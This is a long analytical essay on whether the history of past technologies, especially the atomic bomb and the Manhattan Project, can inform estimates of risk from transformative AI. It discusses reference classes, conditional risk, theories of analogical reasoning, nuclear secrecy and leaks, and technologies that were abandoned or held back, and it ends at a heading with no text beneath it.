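# Can the history of technology inform risk assessment for transformative AI when its arrival is uncertain?

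## What is an analogy asked to do in judging AI risk?

People who try to judge how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might become have no finished example to study, so many reason from older technologies. They cite electricity, genetic engineering and the steam engine, but the most popular comparison is with the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over more than fifty others. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the bomb. People who want to restrain AI also draw on nuclear history when they propose a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

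A historical analogy is an argument from what happened with a past technology to what may happen with AI. "AI is like the bomb" is too vague to be such an argument. A speaker may mean it as a claim about how often such technologies end in disaster, about a cause that could operate again, or about what governments should do. Each claim needs different evidence.

One use of an analogy is to estimate a frequency. If some share of past technologies had ended in catastrophe, that share might be a rough guide to AI's chances. The bomb alone is nearly useless for this, because a frequency taken from one case can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found researchers in the field raising this "n=1 problem" themselves. Estimating a frequency requires more cases. Makrehchi (2025),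 in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, tabulates nuclear weapons alongside writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the exchange of crops and diseases after 1492, the Industrial Revolution and the internet, and observes that none of them was a true "singularity", a break that leaves existing laws and institutions useless. Zero out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if one upheaval in four escaped all control, there would be about a 13 per cent chance (0.75 to the seventh power) that none of the seven did. Makrehchi also picked the seven, and two of them are not technologies. However, Makrehchi does not rely on the count alone, and allows that AI may carry extreme risks at the margin.

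An analogy can also support an argument about mechanism, which doesn't require counting past cases. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to examine why physicists kept working on something they knew could be ruinous. Tallarita hears similar reasons from AI developers today, and concludes that if superintelligent AI is feasible, somebody will almost certainly build it. The argument depends on whether the motives of the 1940s are also at work in AI companies. The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, thinks the setting has changed too much. He contrasts "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" with an industry running on private fortunes and risky debt, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This is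 a good objection to the comparison, but it hardly weakens Tallarita's conclusion, because if a halt would now sink the market, the builders have one more reason to continue.

It also matters which part of nuclear history the analyst borrows. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, likens the danger from AI to nuclear winter, the climate collapse that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the explosions. Gibbons similarly distinguishes a launch order, which kills people directly, from the release of an AI model, where much of the harm would come later from what users do with it.

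People also use the comparison with nuclear weapons to argue for and against particular policies. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences, and find the differences more important. Reactors, centrifuges and fuel are hard to move across a border unseen, while anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has released it openly. Nuclear engineers can also run a power plant without taking the steps specific to bomb-making, and AI has no such dividing line. Klyman and Piliero therefore advise governments to put most of their effort into norms of behaviour rather than into restricting access to the technology. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an article from RWTH Aachen University, disputes the point about dividing lines, arguing that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where the line ran, and that states had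 to negotiate it. Hatz adds that a comparison can be useful because it fails, since we learn something by finding out why IAEA-style inspection would work badly for software. The far-reaching plans for international control that statesmen debated after 1945 also show that proposals on that scale can get a serious hearing.

An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others. The ease of copying software is a strong argument against an IAEA for AI, but it doesn't weaken Tallarita's point about the motives of builders. Neither consideration gives a probability of disaster.

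### How large a change "transformative" means

Much of the debate concerns transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Karnofsky also gave a more testable version, which a system can meet in any of three ways. The first is being able to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. The second is being able to do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of total wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. The third is being a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition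 itself. None of these requires a humanlike mind, and a system might qualify while lacking many human abilities.

Transformative AI means a larger change than most readers assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that people usually took the phrase to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To correct them, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or of either world war.

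Other writers use "transformative" more loosely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), call electricity and the internet both transformative and "normal". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They note that nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy without being a general-purpose technology, one that spreads into many uses across the economy as electricity did. They also argue that electricity by itself changed human life less than the Industrial Revolution did. By Karnofsky's standard, then, electricity was not transformative, although it is the technology people most often compare with transformative AI.

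The number of past cases depends on how large a change must be to count. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tabulate eight general-purpose technologies since 1770, but only the agricultural and industrial revolutions qualify if the change must be as large as those. Karnofsky argued only that, with two such events in about 10,000 years and one of them within the last 300, it would be a mistake to dismiss another as impossible. He did not calculate a rate from these events, but doing so shows why his caution was wise, because the result depends heavily on the starting date. Two events in 10,000 years imply a 0.4 per cent chance in any given twenty years, while one event in 300 years implies between 6 and 7 per cent. Karnofsky's own estimate of at least 10 per cent for the twenty years from 2016 rested mainly on long conversations with AI researchers about technical progress.

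AI systems have since come closer to the unaided science that Karnofsky described. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In METR's earlier results, the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from another METR study that AI has already at least doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, a leading developer. AI does less well at work that calls for judgment. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of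 them useful, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. AI has not yet done that kind of science unaided, nor has it changed the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

### Cases, odds and conditions

The debate uses several terms from forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their frequencies to be informative. For someone about to have a kitchen refitted, it might be the last twenty kitchens the same builder fitted. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome of interest occurred, so if fifteen of the twenty kitchens ran late, the base rate of lateness is 75 per cent. Forecasters who rely on that record take the outside view, as the owner does by planning for a delay because most of the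 builder's earlier jobs ran late. The inside view relies on the details of the case in hand, so the owner might expect no delay because the cabinets have arrived and the plumber is free on Monday.

The kitchen is an easy case because hardly anyone would dispute the choice of reference class. With AI, most of the argument is about which class to choose. Makrehchi's seven upheavals, Karnofsky's two revolutions and the eight general-purpose technologies are all defensible classes, but they differ in size, in membership and in the outcome one would count.

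Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that somebody builds the technology. Multiplying it by the probability that the technology is built by a certain date gives the overall risk of catastrophe by that date. Suppose, with invented figures, that transformative AI has a 30 per cent chance of existing by some date and, if it exists, a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The overall risk by that date is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. Two experts who agree on these figures could still quote different risks, one giving 10 per cent and the other 3 per cent. Tallarita's conclusion is also conditional, but it concerns how likely people are to build superintelligence if it can be built. It leaves open whether superintelligence can be built and what would follow if it were.

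This arithmetic is useful only if the probabilities are reliable enough to multiply. A roulette player knows the odds of red exactly. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on how the system works, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. Most forecasting falls between these extremes. Karnofsky tried to convey this by giving one event a probability of at least 10 per cent with moderate confidence, and of at least 1 per cent with high confidence. People disagree more deeply about the dangers of AI than they did about the bomb. Hatz finds scholars pointing out that Hiroshima produced a common understanding of the nuclear threat, and that nothing has yet done the same for AI.

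### Whether, when and by what route

Anyone who compares AI to the atomic bomb already knows how the bomb's development turned out. A fairer comparison would start from what an analyst could have known in 1933. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and the physicist Leo Szilard had just thought of a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom would release neutrons that split more atoms.

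Nobody then knew whether such a weapon was possible. Szilard could not name an element that would sustain the reaction, and no one could show that one existed. Because the bomb worked, it seems in hindsight to have been possible all along. Nobody yet knows whether AI will ever change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, although forecasters today have working systems to test, which is far more than Szilard had.

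In 1933, even a careful observer could not have known whether the first atomic bomb test was twelve years away or fifty. Hatz dates the discovery of fission to 1938 and the first test to 1945. Several of the studies in Hatz's review concentrate on the years between these events and implicitly treat them as the counterpart of AI's present. This comparison places AI developers at something like 1939, a few years before the decisive event. Their position might be closer to 1933 or earlier, and forecasters still disagree by decades about how much time remains.

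The route to a bomb was just as obscure in 1933. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and Klyman and Piliero explain that much of nuclear control consists of watching for the processes that produce them. In 1933 no one had made plutonium or knew that uranium atoms could split, so a government determined to prevent atomic weapons would not have known what to guard. Many proposals for governing AI treat advanced computer chips the way nuclear control treats uranium, which suits how companies build AI now. But Karnofsky stressed that there are many possible paths to transformative AI. If it came by a path that needed far fewer chips, the history of uranium controls would be much less useful, even though it would still be accurate.

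These gaps in knowledge weaken some uses of the analogy more than others. Doubt about whether transformative AI will exist most weakens frequencies drawn from famous past technologies, because a list of those includes only technologies that were built. Doubt about how transformative AI would be built most weakens policies that depend on controlling a particular ingredient. An argument from rivalry can hold despite all these gaps, because rivals act on what they fear. Szilard and other refugee physicists pressed the American government to act because they expected a German bomb, though Germany never came close to building one.

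## When does a comparison with a past technology hold?

Fear of a rival drove the physicists who pressed for an American bomb, and it may drive AI companies too. A shared motive alone doesn't justify applying a conclusion about one case to the other, and philosophers disagree about what would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the basic form of an analogical argument with one that Thomas Reid made in 1785. Reid noticed that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons and that they turn on their axes. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit them. The Earth is the source, or the familiar case, and a planet such as Mars is the target. Reid listed what the two have in common and concluded that the target may also have something he knew only of the source.

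The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns and sorted the rows using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, which for the bomb and advanced AI would include early warnings from the scientists involved. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the tonnes of uranium that go into a bomb and the ease of copying a finished AI model. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The argument's conclusion belongs in this last group because people don't yet know whether it holds for the target.

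Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because some similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance makes the conclusion more probable, unless we know it to be irrelevant. But irrelevant resemblances are easy to find, as the philosopher Peter Achinstein showed with swans and line segments. If swan A is the same colour as swan B, and B is the same colour as C, then A is the same colour as C. The lengths of line segments follow the same rule. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this resemblance that line segments of one length do too.

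Hesse therefore wanted a causal link, in the source, between the shared features and the inferred one. She also ruled out analogies with a known difference that would break the link. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, but had to stop when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids behave. Requiring a known cause is too strict, though. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he guessed that they would also attract lightning, though he knew of no cause linking this property to the other twelve. He called for an experiment to test the guess, which proved right.

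Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, defends a looser test. The arguer must state a clear link in the source between the shared features and the conclusion. This link may be a cause, but it may also be a statistical pattern or a proof. There must also be no known obstacle to the same link in the target. In Bartha's favourite example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The analogy depends on whether a proof for rectangles can be extended to boxes, not on how much the two look alike. One such proof uses the fact that two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, which is also true of three numbers. If a box has sides a, b and c, the face areas ab, bc and ca have a fixed sum and their product is the square of the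 volume, so the volume is largest when the three areas are equal, as they are in a cube.

Suppose somebody claims that governments will fail to control AI because they failed to control the bomb. Under Bartha's test, they must first identify what made control fail in the 1940s, and then ask whether AI shares that feature. Many differences between bombs and software are irrelevant once that cause is identified. For example, uranium is radioactive and computer chips are not, which matters a great deal to an argument about catching smugglers but hardly at all to one about mistrust between governments.

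In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton doubts that any general test can show when a comparison holds. He thinks that facts about the particular target justify the inference, and that the comparison is often just a convenient way to express them. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and joined up with it, as sunlit peaks do on Earth at dawn, and he concluded that the moon has mountains. He could equally have compared the moon to a head turning in a lamplit room, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. His conclusion depended on the fact that the moving dark patches on the moon were shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. From that fact he could also calculate, with simple geometry, that the tallest peak was about four miles high.

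Engineers use experiments to find where an analogy holds. Hot gas flowing through a pipe loses momentum to friction and heat to the cooler wall. Osborne Reynolds, a nineteenth-century engineer, proposed that the same mechanism governs both losses. In the modern equation, f/8 = St, f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures the rate of heat transfer. Friction is easy to work out from the drop in pressure, but heat transfer is hard to measure, so engineers can use the equation to infer it. If f is 0.02, St is about 0.0025. Experiments have shown that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for liquids and for smooth flow. Nobody has a comparable equation connecting one technology's history with another's, or a laboratory in which to test where it would hold.

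Norton also sees little value in the textbook advice to beware of weak analogies. The analogy between heat and a fluid was not weak by any standard available in the early nineteenth century, and only new experiments showed that it was wrong. Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists, but replies that Norton's account suits only some arguments, because the fact that would settle the matter is very often what the arguer is trying to find out. This is usually the case with AI. People look to the 1940s because they don't already know how companies and governments will behave as AI grows more powerful. The best available procedure is probably the modest one Bartha imagines, in which an advocate presents the analogy to a sceptical critic, who asks what the connection in the source case depends on and whether the target case has it.

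According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some analogical arguments make a conclusion more probable, while others show only that it deserves investigation, and it is hard to convert one kind of support into the other. Darwin thought the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but that was reason enough to test it. Similarly, even a good comparison with the atomic bomb could be a sound reason to investigate whether AI might cause a catastrophe, without supporting any particular probability that it will.

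### Statesmen and their precedents

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's *Thinking in Time* (1986) gives policymakers a quick routine for comparing the present with the past. *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (Harvard Business Review, 2005) condenses it into five questions: what is known, what is unclear, what is presumed, how the present resembles past events, and how it differs from them. According to Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), May's rule of thumb was to keep talking until the group had found at least three similarities and three differences.

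Neustadt and May's best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and examined the ones they used. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but kept one with Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy against a sudden air strike on Cuba. The Pearl Harbor comparison concerned the morality of such a strike, so it would have held whether or not the strike succeeded. Donato admits that it would be simplistic to credit the peaceful outcome to good use of history. Korea in 1950 shows the danger of judging analogies by their results. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May support Truman's initial decision to send troops but fault his habit of drawing false analogies.

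Khong's *Analogies at War* uses declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that analogies shape leaders' decisions and don't just justify them afterwards. Khong contends that three analogies can account for American choices in Vietnam in 1965: the Korean War, the Munich agreement of 1938 that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He draws on psychology to explain why policymakers so often use analogies badly. If he is right, a poor comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project could change what a government does as well as how it explains itself. May's routine would slow such a government down, but it counts likenesses and differences without testing whether they matter, so three of each may all be irrelevant.

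### Nuclear precedents in writing on AI

Hatz reviewed how researchers use the most popular precedent, nuclear technology. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work, combining terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up the reference lists. She included works that focus on AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, but left out those that don't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory and those that make no recommendations. These criteria probably bias the result, because someone who thinks the comparison worthless has little reason to study a nuclear case in depth. The 43 remaining works are therefore likely to come from people who found the comparison useful.

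Hatz sorts these comparisons into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, when people first try to control it. The second is strategy between rival powers. Stafford and colleagues combine the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race, and find that spending on safety can increase danger if it encourages a developer to deploy an immature system sooner. The third is the search for models for international institutions and treaties. The fourth and most recent is domestic safety regulation, where the precedent is the nuclear power station rather than the bomb. One proposal would make AI developers show that certain risks stay below a threshold fixed in advance, as nuclear regulators require. Over time, researchers have shifted from precedents in the 1940s towards later treaties and regulators, and Hatz suspects the most relevant analogy may be changing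 faster than they can study it.

Her central finding is that much of this work doesn't need nuclear weapons and AI to be closely alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, precedents for ambitious proposals, and warnings about what to avoid. The concepts don't require close similarity, because a person can use the idea of deterrence to explain why it would not work between AI companies. The precedents require little similarity. The warnings require more, because "This failed for the bomb, so it will fail for AI" is an argument from analogy, which needs the cause of the failure to be present in both cases.

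The Baruch Plan shows how hard that is to establish. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that countries hand nuclear technology to an international body, which would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for the Centre for the Governance of AI, in work summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). They find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also find that technical experts may matter a great deal if they are politically shrewd, and that policymaking looked more like muddling through than grand strategy.

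Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues stress fairness, because the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That may well be right, and the reason is clear even without a nuclear precedent. But if the mistrust of 1946 would have sunk any plan, however fair, the lesson for AI is different. We can't tell whether it would have, because no fairer plan was tried under the same mistrust. Hatz lists this missing counterfactual, along with the problem of having a single case, as a limit on the whole literature.

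Many critics argue that AI differs too much from past technologies for the comparison to help. They point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it moves fast and in uncertain directions, and experts disagree about its dangers. These differences are the strongest objection to proposals to copy a whole institution, such as an IAEA for AI, because an institution depends on many conditions and a single relevant difference can make the analogy fail. To rebut a narrower argument, a critic has to show which difference matters and how.

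Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, objects to most analogies for AI risk, though not all, because people offer them in place of detailed models or evidence. A 2023 catalogue by Matthijs Maas, which Hatz cites, lists many such analogies, from fire and nuclear fission to the brain, the changing climate and an encounter with aliens. A pessimist can choose aliens and an optimist can choose electricity without either learning anything about AI. Barnett's objection is fair when an argument rests only on similarity. It is weaker against an argument that names a mechanism, because anyone can check whether that mechanism exists in AI companies.

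### Would secrecy buy time for safety?

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, makes an argument of this better kind against the plan to make AI more powerful first and leave work on safety and control until just before it reaches general intelligence. The plan only works if the leading project is well ahead by then, because otherwise a rival will finish while the leader is still making its system safe. Ord looked at how long the bomb project had kept its ideas from the Soviet Union. He concluded that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, the bomb project's laboratory, would lose its key ideas to rivals between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would then be "only just behind", so safety research has to proceed alongside the work on making AI more powerful.

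The evidence for the leaks is strong. Soviet agents collected about 10,000 typed pages, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Readers can check the range Ord gives against his dates.

| What Soviet spies reported | When the Allies had it | When the spies reported it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the British report on building a bomb | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
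| Reactors can make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 in theory, early 1941 in the laboratory | March 1943 | 2 to 3 years |
| A reactor can run on natural uranium | July 1939 as a design | March 1943 | 3 years 8 months |

The length of the longer delays depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If we count from December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team first ran a natural-uranium reactor, the last delay is three months instead of almost four years. So "two months to two years" is a reasonable reading of the record, but the upper end could easily be higher.

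Knowing how to make a bomb was also not enough to build one quickly. The British report reached the Americans too, but the head of their uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. As a result, Moscow had a summary at about the same time as the American physicists, perhaps slightly earlier, and neither country built anything quickly because of it. By October 1945 the Soviet Union had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and its government had been fully committed to building one since Hiroshima, but it didn't test one until 1949. The Americans, with no design to copy, had needed about three years from their own full commitment in September 1942. Shortages of uranium and industrial plant accounted for most of the Soviet delay. In the American programme, too, about two thirds of the money went on construction, and only 8 per cent on research and the Los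 Alamos laboratory. Ord himself distinguishes progress that comes from insight from progress that comes from "grind". His inference that leaked ideas put a rival close behind is only safe where insight is the scarce part.

The argument holds only if people with access are willing to pass the ideas on, and if rivals can recognise and use those ideas and already have most of the facilities and equipment.

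AI companies in 2026 easily meet the condition about access. Ord expected secrets to be harder to keep in peacetime and in business, and AI researchers can change employers and take what they know with them, which the staff of Los Alamos could hardly do. Their motives differ from those of the Soviet spies, many of whom were communists who wanted no money, and some of whom took offence at being offered any. Ord suggests that a belief in open technology could play a similar part to communism, though a job offer from a competitor may be just as effective.

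Leaked information is also easier to use now. American physicists described the creation of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, in a leading journal in 1940, but Soviet scientists missed its importance for three years, until their spies drew attention to plutonium. The leading AI companies employ people with similar training who work on similar systems, so they are unlikely to overlook a competitor's result for long. They also learn a lot without leaks. Ord counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets of the war, and an AI company shows its competitors that a new capability is feasible each time it puts one on sale. Competitors can also learn from what is withheld. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how Soviet physicists noticed papers on fission disappearing from an American journal and took this as confirmation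 that a weapon was possible.

The condition about plant holds for only some rivals. A leading company's closest competitors have large data centres of their own, so they can use a good idea soon after they get it. A developer short of advanced chips would be more like the Soviet Union in late 1945, which had the design but still faced years of building. One complication, which Hatz's review also records, has no counterpart in the 1940s. Copying a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would be closer to stealing a bomb than to stealing its blueprint, because the thief gets the finished product and doesn't have to repeat the training.

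Another difference favours the leader. AI already speeds up AI research, whereas an atomic bomb was no help in designing the next one. If Cotra is right that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, a company that kept its best system to itself might pull further ahead even as its older ideas leaked. Its competitors have AI assistants too, so the leader's gain would depend on how much better its own are.

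Ord anticipates the main objection, that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it had unusual advantages in its existing networks and its many foreign sympathisers. He answers only with a guess that spying will keep working. His own history contains a better answer, which is that scientists in different countries reached the same ideas independently. After the news of fission came out in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. American physicists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in May 1940, German ones in July, and British ones early the next year. When several capable teams know the same science, as the leading AI companies do, a lead in ideas can be short even without spies.

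Some ideas did fail to reach a rival. German scientists made a faulty measurement of graphite, wrongly ruled it out for reactors and never discovered the mistake, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. Leo Szilard had persuaded Fermi not to publish the American results on graphite, but Soviet physicists published the correct finding in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's campaign for secrecy, judges its success limited or ambiguous at best.

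Ord's claim that there would be "almost no lead time" fits the bottom of his range, two months, much better than the top, two years. On the four-month doubling time from METR's earlier results, a rival two months behind would have systems that complete tasks about 70 per cent as long as the leader's, while a rival two years behind would have systems that complete tasks one sixty-fourth as long. Few people would describe a rival two years behind as "only just behind", and two years is a useful amount of time for research.

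The comparison still supports a warning against relying on a long secret lead. Ideas are likely to spread within months among companies that have similar expertise and plenty of computing power, through leaks, departing staff or independent discovery. A lead over a rival that lacks chips could last for years unless somebody steals the model itself. A company seldom knows in advance which kind of rival it will face, so Ord's advice to start safety research early is sound even though his estimate of the delay is rough. The advice assumes that researchers can do useful safety work before the most powerful systems exist. If they can't, an early start gains little, and the leading developers would have to slow down together, where they would face the same problem of mistrust that defeated the Baruch Plan.

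## What if the technology may never be built?

Ord's history of the bomb project is about a technology that worked, as are most of the histories people cite when they discuss AI. Electricity, the steam engine, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons became famous because they arrived. We can learn something from them about conditional risk, the risk a technology poses if it is built, but we can't use them to estimate how often expected technologies get built, because all of them were.

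The overall risk by a given date depends on both:

P(catastrophe by the date) = P(built by the date) × P(catastrophe by the date, given that it is built by then)

Suppose the conditional risk is 5 per cent. Someone who gives the technology a 30 per cent chance of arriving in time should put the overall risk at 1.5 per cent, and someone who gives it a 90 per cent chance should put it at 4.5 per cent. This large disagreement about arrival changes the overall risk by a factor of three. Disagreements about conditional risk are often wider. If two people both give arrival a 90 per cent chance, but one puts the conditional risk at 1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, their estimates of the overall risk are 0.9 and 9 per cent.

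Doubt about whether transformative AI will arrive matters less here because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. Someone who gives arrival a 30 per cent chance and then becomes certain of it only slightly more than triples their estimate of the overall risk. But someone who moves from 1 per cent to 50 per cent multiplies their estimate by fifty. The question of arrival therefore matters most to people who used to think it very unlikely.

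The two factors are also connected, because people sometimes abandon a technology that looks too dangerous. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which nobody built. If people tend to abandon the most alarming designs, the technologies they did build will have done less harm than the abandoned ones would have. The historical record would therefore understate the danger of a technology whose developers go ahead despite the warnings.

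### Foreseen and still missing

To estimate the chance that a technology will arrive, we need to include those that people expected and didn't get, such as molecular assemblers. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would bond atoms into chosen patterns and could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", as quoted in GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. According to *Drexler’s nanotech forecast*, he expected them within thirty years. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of proponents, says that the first attempt to describe a complete route to a working nanofactory came in 2025. Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* judges Drexler's vision largely unrealised, but finds the progress in AI since Kurzweil's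 forecast beyond doubt.

People disagree about why no one has built assemblers. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* reports extreme scepticism among scientists about Drexler's designs and says the engineering obstacles may be insurmountable. *Drexler's nanotech forecast* drops an earlier view that a credible fear of Al Qaeda working on nanotechnology in 2001 would probably have been enough to get it built. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that the path is open again. Forty years without an assembler are consistent with physics ruling assemblers out, but also with a lack of money or tools. The difference matters for forecasting, because in the first case waiting longer won't help, while in the second assemblers could still arrive quickly.

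Fusion power is unavailable for a different reason. Physicists have known since the hydrogen bomb that people can release fusion energy, and in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that they would learn to control it within two decades. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but no power station sells fusion electricity yet. A technology can work in the laboratory for years without changing the economy. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so impressive systems alone would not show that it has arrived.

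The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is a reason to expect that most of these gaps will eventually close. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* explains it as the claim that civilisation will obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. The conjecture could well be true and still be little use for estimating risk by a particular date, because it sets no deadline. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the workshops of his day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. The conjecture also applies only to possible technologies, and whether the technology is possible is one of the things in doubt.

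### Possible but held back

People have held back some technologies that were possible and valuable. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". One of her examples is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

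In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to profit from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three investigated cases: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at about a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.

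According to the same analysis, it is unclear who was tempted. Nobody could have collected those trillions, because the benefits of a cooler planet would be spread over everyone. AI companies can charge for what they make, so AI would probably be harder to hold back than these cases suggest.

According to Sandberg's survey, bans also tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when a single authority can decide. Few armies wanted lasers designed to blind soldiers, and a 1995 treaty banned them before anyone had used them in battle. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. Training a leading AI model requires large facilities, which would help a ban, but demand is strong and there are many developers. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training a dangerous system may be hard to tell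 from one updating a search engine. Maas observes that restraint was easier when a project had a long way to go and nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, which is not true of AI companies.

Cases of restraint are also easy to overlook. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb, but people remember the ones that succeeded. When a state gives up a weapon, later observers tend to assume it would never have worked. AI had a similar reversal in the early 1990s, when the Pentagon's research agency cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

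Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further checking. For example, he attributes the early decline of the electric car to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Even if every case were accurate, the collection would not show how often restraint occurs, because Maas selected cases for restraint, just as the usual list includes only technologies that arrived. A better sample would start from predictions made before anyone knew the outcome. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) suggests collecting ambitious technologies predicted between about 1850 and 1920 and counting how many were built, but he left that to future research and estimated AI's chances another way.

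### Davidson's estimate

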